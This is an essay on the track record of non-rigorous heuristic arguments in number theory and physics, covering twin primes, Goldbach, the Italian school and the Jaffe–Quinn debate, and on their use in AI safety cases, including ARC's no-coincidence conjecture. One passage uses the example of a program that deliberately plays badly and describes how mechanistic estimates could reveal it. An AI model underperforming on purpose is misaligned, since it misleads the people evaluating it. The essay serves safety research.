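# How reliable non-rigorous heuristic arguments have been in mathematics and physics, and what that means for AI safety cases

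## What a heuristic argument is and how its record can be scored

A heuristic argument derives a conclusion by filling gaps in the reasoning with plausible assumptions, and a later argument can overturn it. Mathematicians and physicists use such arguments routinely. A number theorist may estimate how often two primes lie close together by treating the primes as if they were scattered at random. A physicist may estimate how fast a gas spreads through a room by treating the velocities of its molecules as uncorrelated. Neither assumption is literally true, because whether a number is prime is a fixed fact, and two molecules that have just collided have correlated velocities.

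Mathematicians later proved many of the conclusions of heuristic arguments and refuted others, so the method has a record. Some people think this record justifies a good deal of trust in careful heuristic arguments, while others would accept only proof. Still others accept that the method has succeeded in mathematics and physics but doubt that this success carries over to neural networks, which are products of training and may not behave like primes or gases. The disagreement matters because people may come to use such arguments to help decide whether an AI system is safe to use.

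Such decisions can rest on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. For an AI model, much of the evidence comes from tests, and tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried. If a model does something dangerous once in a billion conversations, a million test conversations will almost certainly miss it. A proof could cover every input, but no developer has such a proof for a large language model. A developer might instead study the network, work out why it behaves as it does, and calculate how often the dangerous behaviour should occur. The result would be a mechanistic estimate, one derived from the network's weights and structure rather than from sampled runs. The calculation will probably include a step that nobody can prove, which makes the explanation a heuristic argument. For instance, if the model misbehaves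 only when two internal conditions both hold, the developer might assume that the conditions are unrelated and multiply their small probabilities. If the conditions tend to occur together, the estimate could be far too low.

### Proof, conjecture and heuristic argument

A proof derives a statement from accepted axioms by steps that each follow with certainty, so one valid proof settles the question for good. A conjecture is a statement proposed as true without a proof. The word refers only to the claim, not to the grounds for it, which may be a heuristic argument, a table of numbers, an analogy or a hunch.

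A heuristic argument looks much like a proof in which some steps are assumptions. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), a paper from the AI safety research group Alignment Research Center, gives examples from number theory, cryptography and the physics of colliding balls. In each example, the only unproved step is an assumption that certain quantities are independent. This assumption makes heuristic estimates much easier to find than proofs, because an estimate has to account only for the structure that somebody has noticed, while a proof has to rule out every other correlation or coincidence.

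A heuristic argument gives a reason why an answer should come out as it does, unless the problem contains some structure that the argument's author overlooked. Mathematicians also have other grounds for belief short of proof. *Is it plausible* (2023), an essay on how mathematicians judge unproved statements, describes reasoning from consequence: if a statement implies things already known to be true, confidence in it rises, even though nobody has derived it. Patterns in data can also support a statement without explaining it. Someone who lists many twin primes (primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13) and concludes that the list never ends has extrapolated without giving a reason why it should continue. Similarly, a simulation can measure how quickly a model room cools when the window opens, but the measurement alone does not explain the result.

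Two conjectures that the number theorists G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published in 1923 illustrate the difference. The first is that a cluster of primes with fixed spacing, such as n, n + 2 and n + 6, recurs forever unless divisibility by some prime rules it out. A heuristic argument supports it. The second is that no stretch of k consecutive numbers further along contains more primes than the first k numbers do. Hardy and Littlewood supported this one with the loose reason that primes thin out and an examination of the primes below 200. In 1972 Douglas Hensley and Ian Richards proved that the two conjectures cannot both be true (Caldwell, *An Amazing Prime Heuristic*, 2021). Most mathematicians keep the first and expect the second to be false.

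### The twin prime estimate

To estimate how many twin prime pairs there are up to some large number N, we can start with the prime number theorem. It implies that a random whole number of size about N is prime with probability close to 1/log N, where log is the natural logarithm. At N = 100 million, log N is about 18.4, so roughly one number in 18 near there is prime.

Extending the estimate from single primes to pairs requires the chance that x and x + 2 are both prime, which nobody knows how to calculate exactly. The presumption of independence treats two events as unrelated until someone finds a reason to link them, so their probabilities can be multiplied. The chance for a pair is then 1/(log N)², and the expected number of pairs up to N is N/(log N)², or 294,706 for N = 100 million. A finer version accounts for smaller numbers being prime more often by adding up 1/(log t)² for all t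 up to N, instead of using the value at N throughout. Zujev's *The Use of Heuristical Estimate in Number Theory* gives this sum as 333,530. The true count is 440,312, so even the finer estimate is about a quarter too low.

*On the Twin Prime Conjecture* (Maynard, 2019) explains the shortfall one small prime at a time. Two unrelated numbers are both odd with probability 1/4, but x and x + 2 are both odd half the time, since one is odd exactly when the other is. The naive estimate is therefore too low by a factor of 2. Two unrelated numbers both escape divisibility by 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. For x and x + 2 to escape it, x must avoid two of the three possible remainders, which has probability 1/3, so the correction for 3 is a factor of 3/4. For 5 the factor is 15/16, for 7 it is 35/36, and for any odd prime p it is (1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)². The factors approach 1 quickly, and the product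 of all of them, including the 2, is 2 × 0.660..., or about 1.32. Number theorists call 0.660... the twin prime constant, C₂.

| Estimate of twin prime pairs up to 100 million | Value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| N/(log N)² | 294,706 | −33% |
| Sum of 1/(log t)² | 333,530 | −24% |
| 2C₂ × N/(log N)² | 389,107 | −12% |
| 2C₂ × sum of 1/(log t)² | 440,368 | +0.01% |
| True count | 440,312 | |

The 389,107 in the table, which comes from Caldwell, is still off because it assumes that primes are as scarce all the way up to N as they are near N. The constant itself is accurate, since dividing the true count by the uncorrected sum gives 1.3202, against a predicted 1.3203. The agreement also holds much further out. In Maynard's figures for 10¹⁵, the corrected estimate misses by about 750,000 pairs out of 1.18 trillion, less than one part in a million.

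Much less has been proved. Maynard reports that, for large N, mathematicians can show that the true count is at most about 3.4 times the predicted one, but they have no matching lower bound and cannot even show that there are infinitely many twin primes. They can show that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, prompted by Romyar Sharifi, reduced that distance to 182 in *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026). The statistician Weijie Su, who had reached 186 with the same model, told Han (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that a proof of the twin prime conjecture was still far off. The available methods have trouble distinguishing numbers with an even number of prime factors from those with an odd number, and Su does not expect finer optimisation to overcome this difficulty.

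Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, named the two steps of this calculation in 2012. His basic heuristic is to expect events to behave as if they were independent when there is no obvious reason for them to be strongly correlated. When events have an obvious correlation but no one suspects any other, his advanced heuristic is to expect independence after conditioning on whatever produces the known correlation. For twin primes, that means sorting numbers by their remainders on division by 2, 3, 5 and so on, discarding the classes that cannot contain a twin prime, and presuming independence within the rest.

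The basic heuristic can go completely wrong. Only one pair of neighbouring numbers x and x + 1 are both prime, 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbours is even. Yet the heuristic gives the same answer as before, about 333,530 pairs up to 100 million and infinitely many in all. *Are There Infinitely Many Primes?* (2007) likewise points out that for a prime p above 2, the chance that p + 1 is prime is 0, not 1/log(p + 1). The advanced heuristic corrects the error because its correction factor for the prime 2 is zero here, but only if someone has thought to check divisibility by 2. Caldwell mentions a related mistake. Adding up 1/log(3ⁿ − 1) over all n ≥ 1 suggests that infinitely many of the numbers 3ⁿ − 1 are prime, although all of them are even and only the first, 2, is prime.

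### Chance and overlooked arguments

Christiano and colleagues distinguish two reasons why such an estimate may be wrong, one of which is chance. Between 10,000 and 10,100, the naive estimate gives each x about a 1 in 100 chance of starting a twin prime pair, so one expects about one pair, and finding none or several would not be surprising. There are four, beginning at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. With the factor of 1.32 included, the expected number is about 1.6, and a random process with that average would produce four or more about 7% of the time.

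The other reason is defeasibility, meaning that someone may notice a link between the events that changes the whole estimate. The calculation accounts for chance but not for this possibility. In the case of x and x + 1, the presumption of independence assigns probability 1 to a false conclusion. That probability is correct given the assumption, but it is not evidence that the assumption holds. This kind of error is more troubling for a safety case. A calculated risk of one in a billion covers only chance within the argument. The probability of argument failure, which is the probability that the reasoning behind the estimate is flawed, is separate and may be many times larger.

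Some overlooked arguments are easier to find than others. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Goldbach conjecture is probably correct* distinguishes a heuristic argument that missed something a more sophisticated one would include from one that "was wrong" with no known repair of that kind. The estimate for neighbouring primes is easy to repair, because it only overlooks the fact that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. If an estimate failed and nobody could say what it had left out, there would be much less reason to trust the next estimate of the same kind.

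### Four grades

"Right" and "wrong" are too coarse for a record like this. The naive twin prime estimate is off by a quarter and still seems to have the essentials right. Four questions separate the cases:

1. Did the argument get the yes or no right, for example whether there are infinitely many of something?
2. Did it get the rate of growth right?
3. Did it get the constant right?
4. Did it get the extreme cases right, such as the longest gap or the most crowded stretch?

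Counts of twin primes suggest that the naive estimate gets the growth rate right but the constant wrong, and that the corrected estimate gets both right. Both estimates predict infinitely many twin primes, which no one has proved. The naive estimate for x and x + 1 also predicts infinitely many prime pairs, but this is false because one of the two numbers is always even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

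Zujev gives an example where a heuristic argument correctly predicts infinitely many solutions but gets their growth rate wrong. The example counts right-angled triangles with whole-number sides and a hypotenuse below R. If a² + b² were a perfect square as often as a typical number of its size, there would be about 0.39 × R such triangles. The true count grows like R log R, because doubling or tripling a triangle's sides gives another such triangle. The count divided by R therefore rises, from 0.52 at R = 100 to 1.98 at R = 1,000,000.

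Extreme cases are the most demanding test, because a weak correlation that barely moves an average can change how often rare events happen. The Cramér model treats each whole number n as "prime" with probability 1/log n, independently of the others, and its best-known failures are in extreme cases. Safety cases are largely about rare events, so the fourth grade is more directly relevant to them than the third.

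### Why any tally is biased

The percentage of recorded heuristic arguments that succeeded would be a poor measure of their reliability, because the record is biased in both directions. People retell famous failures because they are surprising, but few publish the fact that a routine estimate came out as expected, so heuristic arguments look less reliable than they are. Other biases make them look more reliable. Gowers (2023) argues that mathematicians need probabilistic judgments to search efficiently for proofs, because they must decide which approaches to drop. If they mostly try to prove what their heuristics favour, heuristic successes will be overrepresented among theorems.

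The tally omits unsettled cases, which are not a random sample. Some errors may be impossible to find. Hensley and Richards suspected that nobody would ever compute a counterexample to the conjecture about stretches of primes, even if it is false. Without their theorem, the conjecture could have seemed sound indefinitely.

Christiano and colleagues came closest to a systematic sample by drawing at random from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They estimate that they could find a heuristic argument they consider convincing for more than 75% of the conjectures, and that about 30% follow from the Cramér model alone. They warn against taking these figures too seriously because they could not control for their own bias or check how often equally convincing arguments support false conclusions. The survey also cannot measure how often the heuristic arguments are right,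 because the problems are still open.

Hindsight is a further difficulty. In the triangle example, Zujev knew the true counts, saw that the first estimate disagreed with them, and looked for what it had missed. This is a reasonable way to learn a technique, but a match is weak evidence for a method if the corrections stop only once the numbers fit. The twin prime constant is much better evidence because Hardy and Littlewood published it in 1923, decades before the counts up to 10¹⁵. Caldwell notes that they also asked other mathematicians to check their formulas by computation. A success therefore deserves more weight when the prediction came before the check, and a fair score has to record the date of the prediction along with the grade and whether the check was a proof or a computation.

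## The case for trusting heuristic arguments

People who trust careful heuristic arguments accept that such arguments sometimes fail, but they think a heuristic argument, much like a scientific theory, can become trustworthy when its precise predictions turn out to be right. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has explained how this works in mathematics. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), extends the same reasoning to neural networks.

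### Pólya's rules

In 1954 the mathematician George Pólya published rules for how a confirmed consequence should change belief in a conjecture. Suppose that A implies B, and B turns out to be true. If B would have been very unlikely without A, then A becomes much more credible. If B was likely anyway, A becomes only a little more credible. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, derives both rules from Bayes's formula:

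P(A given B) = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B given not-A) × P(not-A)]

Someone who starts out 50% confident in A becomes 99% confident after learning that B is true, if B had only a 1% chance of being true without A. If that chance was 90%, their confidence rises only to about 53%.

Gowers calls such reasoning pseudo-Bayesian because mathematicians rarely attach numbers to their beliefs. Speaking as a non-expert, though, he gave at least a 90% chance to the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the primes are distributed.

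### Why mathematicians believe Goldbach's conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 4 is the sum of two odd primes. Computers have confirmed it up to 4 × 10¹⁸. By Pólya's rules, each confirmation is only weak evidence, because primes are so plentiful that a given large even number would very probably be a sum of two primes even if the conjecture failed elsewhere. Some patterns in number theory also break down only at enormous numbers.

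The number of ways to write each even number as a sum of two primes is much better evidence. The random model that predicts it starts from the Cramér model, rules out every number with a small factor, and raises the probability for the remaining numbers to compensate. For example, if an even number n is a multiple of 3 and p is any prime other than 3, then n − p is not a multiple of 3, which makes it more likely to be prime. If n is not a multiple of 3, then n − p is a multiple of 3 for about half of all primes p. Multiples of 3 should therefore have about twice as many representations as other even numbers. Taking the other small primes into account gives a formula for every n, and Gowers reports that the true counts match it remarkably well.

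Pólya's rules allow a large increase in confidence from a match like this. The formula predicts a specific number for each n, so it had many chances to fail. The model behind it also makes predictions that hold for other questions, such as the number of twin primes.

If the model is right, Goldbach's conjecture is almost certainly true. The model predicts more than 10¹⁵ ways to write each even number just beyond the range that computers have checked as a sum of two primes. The chance that such a number has none is then less than e^(−10¹⁵), and this chance shrinks so fast for larger numbers that the total over all of them is still negligible.

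Gowers argues that we may not know how credible a statement is until we see what it follows from. Someone who has only checked individual even numbers has moderate grounds for believing Goldbach's conjecture. They have much better grounds once they notice that it follows from a model with many successful predictions. This is his reply to the worry that the reasoning is circular, since the model more or less implies the conjecture and so should not be the better supported of the two.

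A more serious worry is that the primes are not random. They are produced by removing the multiples of 2, 3, 5 and so on, and such an orderly process could leave hidden structure. Gowers thinks this structure would probably have shown up in the counts by now. He adds that mathematicians understand the primes' apparent randomness well enough to have proved some related results, such as that every odd number from 9 onwards is a sum of three odd primes.

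### The no-coincidence principle

A number is normal if every string of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would in a random sequence. Mathematicians widely believe that π is normal, but when Gowers wrote, they could not even rule out that all its digits after some point are 0s and 1s. The first 62.8 trillion digits show no sign of a pattern. Gowers adds that any bias would need a cause, and that almost every cause he can imagine would produce a visible bias within the first million digits.

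The claim that a bias would need a reason is an instance of what Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, which says that any mathematical fact that looks like an outrageous coincidence has a reason behind it, though the reason need not be a proof. The principle also gives a meaning to the statement that π is "almost certainly" normal, even though π either is normal or is not. Gowers takes the statement to mean that the kind of strange reason needed to make π non-normal seldom exists. He bases the principle on mathematical experience and finds it mysterious that it should hold.

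The no-coincidence principle applies only to statements that are natural enough. A coincidence is outrageous only if it is both very improbable and very simple to describe. For example, six 9s in a row appear within the first 800 digits of π, which would happen in fewer than one in a thousand random sequences. Gowers finds the run surprising but sees no need to explain it, since many other patterns would have been just as striking.

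Naturalness also affects what the evidence can support. Every calculation so far agrees with Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. The calculations agree equally well with the claim that this is true except for powers of 2^1,000,000,000. But nobody should believe that claim, because it would be false if the pattern seen so far continued. Gowers suggests that a statement is more natural the less it depends on arbitrary constants such as 2^1,000,000,000. He has no watertight definition, so applying the principle takes judgment.

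His own hard case is the number

e^(π√163) = 262537412640768743.99999999999925...

The number e^(π√163) is not whole, but its first twelve decimal places are all 9s. Number theory expresses it as a series that begins with 640320³ + 744, a whole number, and the remaining terms together are tiny. Someone who knew nothing special about 163 would reasonably but wrongly expect the digits after the decimal point to look random, with about a one in a trillion chance of landing this close to a whole number. Someone who had calculated only the first twelve decimal places might conclude, also reasonably but wrongly, that the number is exactly whole.

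This case is consistent with the no-coincidence principle, since the near miss does have a reason. The estimate of one in a trillion was wrong because it did not account for hidden structure. The principle therefore implies only that a badly wrong heuristic estimate has an explanation, not that any particular estimate is right.

Some mathematicians reject even that. Zeilberger (2008), in *Opinion 90*, says that believing every coincidence has a reason is like a religious faith, and argues that many striking facts are true "Just Because". One example is that e begins 2.718281828, where 1828 appears twice in a row. Gowers could reply that this coincidence is not outrageous, since four digits match the previous four by chance one time in 10,000 and there are many patterns to notice.

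Zeilberger's main example is harder to dismiss. Ira Gessel had conjectured a very simple formula for the number of certain paths on a grid, although similar families of paths have very complicated counts. Zeilberger and two colleagues proved the formula by computer, but their proof gave no hint of why the answer was simple. He offered $100 for a short proof without a computer and hoped that nobody would claim it. Alin Bostan, Irina Kurkova and Kilian Raschel later found a human proof. Zeilberger had already said that such a proof would remove only one of his examples. The dispute is difficult to settle because someone may later find an explanation for any apparent coincidence.

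### How many conjectures have a heuristic argument

Gowers chose famous examples, Goldbach's conjecture and the normality of π. Christiano and colleagues at ARC give a broader picture with their survey of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved number theory problems. They sampled conjectures of varying difficulty and recorded how often they could find a convincing argument within an hour.

Christiano and colleagues base their estimate of more than 75% on this. Besides the conjectures that follow from the Cramér model, another 6% or so follow from a standard heuristic for equations in whole numbers, which compares the number of candidate solutions with the chance that each one works. Most of the conjectures without an argument were hard to assess, or even to state, without specialist knowledge. Christiano and colleagues think an expert could probably raise the share above 90%, but this is a guess,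 since no expert tried.

The survey counts the arguments that are available but can't show how many are correct, because the problems were unsolved and the researchers judged their own arguments. The share may also be high partly because mathematicians often propose conjectures that a heuristic argument has suggested. The survey does support the more modest claim that the presumption of independence applies to most of the questions number theorists ask. To learn how often it gives the right answer, somebody would have to write the arguments down now and score them as proofs and refutations arrive.

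### A version for circuits

Gowers's principle depends on what a mathematician finds outrageous, which makes it hard to test. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* therefore replaces the outrageous coincidence with an exact property of circuits. Each circuit takes 3n bits as input, returns 3n bits, and is reversible, which means that different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

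A short heuristic calculation shows how unlikely this is:

1. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, because the other 2n bits can take any values.
2. If the circuit shuffles strings at random, each of these inputs has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an output that ends in n zeros.
3. On average, 2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ⁿ of the inputs will do so.
4. If the outcomes are roughly independent, the chance that none of them does is (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ), or about e^(−2ⁿ).

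With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and about 1,024 of them should give outputs that also end in ten zeros. The chance that none do is e^(−1,024), or roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. This probability falls so fast as n grows that one would not expect any circuit of reasonable size to have property P by luck.

Some circuits have it all the same. A circuit that flips every bit turns a string ending in zeros into a string ending in ones, so it has property P for an obvious reason. ARC conjectures that every circuit with property P has a reason of some kind, and that the reason is short enough to write down and check. More exactly, the conjecture states that there is a fast checking program that receives a circuit along with a string of advice, and that meets two conditions:

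- For every circuit with property P, some reasonably short advice makes the program accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

"Fast" and "reasonably short" mean that the running time and the length of the advice grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.

The advice plays the role of a heuristic argument, and it can be misleading. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest. Whether an output ends in n zeros then depends on only 2ⁿ cases, each with a 1 in 2ⁿ chance, so the circuit has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. The program has to accept the circuits of this type that have the property. It may also accept those that don't, because the only visible structure is the same in both.

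ARC reached this formulation after discarding simpler ones. One, about circuits that output 1 on every input, failed because many deep random circuits give a constant output anyway, and because a program could try a few inputs without any advice.

### Objections to the circuit conjecture

The conjecture resembles a statement that most complexity theorists believe is false. If the program had to reject every circuit without property P, rather than just 99% of random circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means, roughly, that whenever a "yes" answer to a problem has a short certificate that is easy to check, a "no" answer has one too. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, also thinks that NP and coNP differ, but he argues that the gap between 99% and 100% matters a great deal. Nearly all random strings look random, with about as many 0s as 1s, but a few do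 not. The task is much easier if the program is allowed to misjudge such exceptions.

The 99% figure is somewhat arbitrary. Eric Neyman, another ARC researcher, calls it a lazy way to avoid some complications and suspects the true share is much closer to 100%. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that the share can come as close to 100% as one likes, given an extra assumption called reduction-regularity. Neyman has not formed a view on whether that assumption is plausible. He also reports that many theoretical computer scientists think the original conjecture is false.

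A deeper objection is that many truths about computation seem to have no explanation. A simple program may run for exactly 15,000 steps and then stop, and the only way to find this out may be to run it. Hilton answers by comparing how improbable a fact is with how long its description is. Ten bits can single out any one of 1,024 statements. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, and none of those needs an explanation. The principle covers only facts far more improbable than their description length can account for, and ARC chose property P to be such a fact.

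Sceptics can also point to Kurt Gödel's result that in any given proof system, some theorems have only extraordinarily long proofs. A system of heuristic arguments might have similar blind spots. ARC stresses that a reason need not be a proof, and cites Chebyshev's bias, an imbalance among the primes that mathematicians could explain heuristically without fully proving it. That distinction weakens the comparison with Gödel's result, but heuristic arguments could still have blind spots.

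Direct evidence for the conjecture is thin. Neyman reports that in ARC's experiments, small circuits with property P had an obvious structure that explained it. For large circuits, belief in the conjecture rests mainly on the intuition behind it. ARC doubts that the standard axioms of mathematics are enough to prove the conjecture even if it is true, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by luck. A disproof is possible, and ARC has said that it might then lose faith in the explainability of neural networks and change direction.

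### From mathematics to neural networks

Christiano (2026) made the case for trusting heuristic arguments about neural networks in *Returning to ARC*, written when he returned to lead ARC in August 2026. He begins with ordinary computational experiments, such as simulating billiard balls or checking how often random numbers are prime. People who try to predict the result by analysing the process are often surprised at first. For example, the balls might gather on one side of the table when people expected them to spread evenly. But Christiano writes that in "essentially every case" people eventually understood the process well enough for their analysis to agree approximately with the result.

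Neural networks are the main exception. Nobody can calculate from the weights of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 what fraction of a set of random maths problems it will solve, though anyone can measure this by testing the model. Christiano hypothesizes that such a model is far more complex than anything mathematicians have explained, but not different in kind. He divides this hypothesis into two parts and considers one much more likely than the other.

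The first bet is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He considers this very likely to be true.

The second is that people can find the explanations with reasonable effort. Mathematicians have both discovered and explained thousands of phenomena by hand, which suggests to Christiano that explaining something is not much harder than finding it. Developers find a network's behaviour by gradient descent, the automatic process that adjusts its weights during training, so a similar process might find the explanation. He thinks this is less likely than not. Christiano (2026), in *Explaining computational phenomena*, a talk given on 31 August, also used the history of mathematics to argue that explanations may be efficiently discoverable.

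These explanations would probably be too large for a person to read, so people would use them to calculate estimates instead. Christiano gives the example of a chess program that deliberately plays badly in certain situations. Its explanation would not include a statement that the program had stopped trying. But an estimate of its chance of winning, calculated from the explanation, would drop in exactly those situations, without anyone having to play out the games. A developer could estimate in the same way how likely a model's action is to look terrible on closer investigation.

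The historical argument has two weaknesses. "Essentially every case" is an impression rather than a count, and puzzles that people gave up on are easier to forget than puzzles they solved. In many of the successes, people also knew the result already and could revise their analysis until it fitted, whereas a safety case needs explanations that are right about behaviour nobody has observed. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) aims for more than fitting known results. It wants its estimates to be more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes an algorithm that achieves this on average for simple networks with random weights.

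Trained networks have proved harder, and Christiano acknowledges that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest of them. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

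## The case for accepting only proof

Mathematicians already treat the conclusion of the kind of argument Christiano wants to rely on as a conjecture until somebody proves it, and they don't allow anyone to use it as a theorem before then. Defenders of this rule can accept that most careful heuristic arguments reach true conclusions. They worry that a wrong argument can convince the same experts as a right one, and that later work then relies on the mistake.

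### Jaffe and Quinn's warning

The best-known defence of the rule appeared in 1993, when physicists were using non-rigorous methods to find striking new results in geometry. In *Theoretical mathematics*, Jaffe and Quinn argued that proof does for mathematics what experiment does for physics. Physicists can use loose derivations because experiments will eventually expose the mistakes, but mathematicians who give up proof lose that correction. They did not think computer calculations could replace proof, since they expected conclusions drawn from test cases to have exceptions.

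Jaffe and Quinn called unproved work "theoretical mathematics" and saw several dangers in it. It can drift from the truth without anyone noticing, and other mathematicians cannot tell which parts are safe to use. Students copy the style without the background that makes it work. Less obviously, if a famous mathematician announces a theorem without a full proof, whoever later proves it gets little credit for filling in the details, so people avoid the job and the area stalls.

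In most of their examples, the speculation was right and the harm was lost time. Many people expected that phase transitions occur in quantum field theory, and in 1973 Roland Dobrushin and Robert Minlos announced a proof. Jaffe and two colleagues, who had been working on the same problem, stopped, then resumed two years later when no proof had appeared. They eventually found two proofs, and Dobrushin and Minlos then retracted their announcement.

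Jaffe and Quinn wanted to keep speculation but label it. They proposed that authors write "conjecture" instead of "theorem", "predict" instead of "show" and "supporting argument" instead of "proof", and ideally put a warning in the title. They also wanted a major share of the credit to go to whoever proves the result.

### Thurston and Atiyah reply

The journal published replies to the article. Its editor, Palais, explained in *Editor's column* that he had invited them, some from people the article named, and that readers should not treat them as a referendum.

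Atiyah, in *Responses to “Theoretical Mathematics”*, agreed that mathematicians should separate proved results from heuristic ones, but found the article's tone "too authoritarian". He argued that new areas need a period of dubious reasoning, and that mathematics would have been poorer if such rules had restrained Leonhard Euler, who worked with divergent series. He also disputed the article's point about credit. W. V. D. Hodge's proof of his theory of harmonic forms was faulty and better analysts repaired it, yet mathematicians still honour Hodge for the idea.

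William Thurston had a personal reason to object. Jaffe and Quinn had cited his theorem about the geometry of certain three-dimensional spaces as a "roadblock" because he never published the full proof. In his reply, *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston insisted that he had a complete proof, which he had explained to many audiences. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote this reply often forget that he was defending his own work. Grigori Perelman later proved Thurston's more general conjecture.

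Thurston argued more broadly that mathematics is reliable mainly because people think critically about ideas, and only secondarily because they check formal steps. As a student, he learned that experts knew some published theorems were false. He did not want weaker standards of proof, but he doubted that full proofs would keep mathematicians working in a field. He had published proofs of his most important theorems in his first subject, foliations, but mathematicians still left the field within a couple of years. He blamed papers that outsiders found hard to read and a system that left newcomers little credit to earn.

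Jaffe and Quinn replied in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* that informal knowledge works for someone of Thurston's ability, but that most mathematicians depend on the written record. A regulator reading a safety case is in much the same position as those mathematicians, with no access to the private doubts of the developer's staff.

Both sides cited Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in June 1993. Thurston noted that experts had quickly come to believe it because of its high-level ideas. Jaffe and Quinn replied in December that the details were still inconclusive. The experts were right about the theorem, but the first proof had a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired in 1994.

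### The Italian school

Jaffe and Quinn's most serious example was the Italian school of algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. From the late nineteenth century, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques, Francesco Severi and others relied heavily on geometric intuition. Their classification of algebraic surfaces was a great achievement, and later mathematicians largely confirmed it but rejected some of the school's other claims.

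In the early 1930s Severi studied finite sets of points on a surface. He treated two sets as equivalent if a certain kind of continuous movement carries one to the other, and believed that finitely many parameters could describe all the resulting classes. In 1968 David Mumford proved that this was false for a wide range of surfaces, including every smooth surface in three-dimensional projective space whose equation has degree 4 or more. The error had stood for about 35 years, and Mumford exposed it with a technique that Severi had used.

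In 1946 Severi also published a proof that a surface of degree 6 can have at most 52 nodes, points where the surface looks like the tip of a double cone. By 1982 Fabrizio Catanese and Giuseppe Ceresa had constructed examples with up to 64, and in 1996 Wolf Barth found one with 65. Severi was wrong about an extreme case, the kind that matters most for safety.

Other claims were true but had faulty proofs. Severi argued in 1921 that plane curves with a given degree and number of nodes form a single family, and Joe Harris gave the first correct proof in 1986. In 1904 Enriques published a flawed algebraic proof of a theorem about deforming curves on a surface. Henri Poincaré proved the theorem by other means in 1910, but a correct algebraic proof came only with Alexander Grothendieck's work around 1960.

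Labels would not have prevented these errors, because Severi and Enriques thought they had proofs. In his reply to Jaffe and Quinn, the historian Jeremy Gray observed that a label helps only if the author knows the argument is incomplete, and that referees may share the author's mistaken confidence. The stronger lesson of the Italian school is that someone has to check the argument by a standard independent of the intuition that produced it.

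Rebuilding the subject on firmer foundations took decades. The Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages, now sets out those foundations. The company Axiom Math has translated all of it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and announced the result in November 2026 in *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*.

### How often published proofs are wrong

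The Italian record supports accepting only proof if ordinary published proofs are much more reliable, but nobody has a good estimate of their error rate. Jaffe and Quinn thought papers in refereed core journals were "nearly always sound", while Thurston remembered published theorems that experts knew were wrong, but none of them had counted. Many errors are found only when someone has a reason to rewrite a proof in full detail. In 2024, for instance, Antoine Chambert-Loir found an error in a 60-year-old proof while helping to translate it for a computer. Wheeler (2024) reports in “Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof” that it was quickly fixed.

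The largest check so far concerns the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries that can be combined and undone, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification sorts them all into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

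Most of the problems found were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing hypotheses, but 34 were noteworthy departures from the published record, or about one per 440 pages and one for every 15 articles. This rate is only a rough guide to mathematics in general, since experts had studied this proof unusually closely and a long collaboration offers more places for mistakes.

The most substantial problem was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), John Walter's 1986 proof relied on a claim that fails for PSL₂(49), a simple group with 58,800 elements. Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to find another route, which required a new theorem. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true although the proof was wrong.

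An earlier gap was larger. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but, as 虎嗅网 recounts, part of the proof was missing until a 1,221-page paper supplied it in 2004. For 21 years, people could cite the classification as a theorem even though nobody had fully proved it. Still, neither repair changed the list of groups.

This supports Thurston's view that mathematicians' understanding can be sounder than their written proofs. It also weakens the contrast between proofs and heuristic arguments, since a printed proof can contain an unnoticed false step too. Someone who accepts only proof can respond by accepting only computer-checked proofs.

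### What a proof checker guarantees

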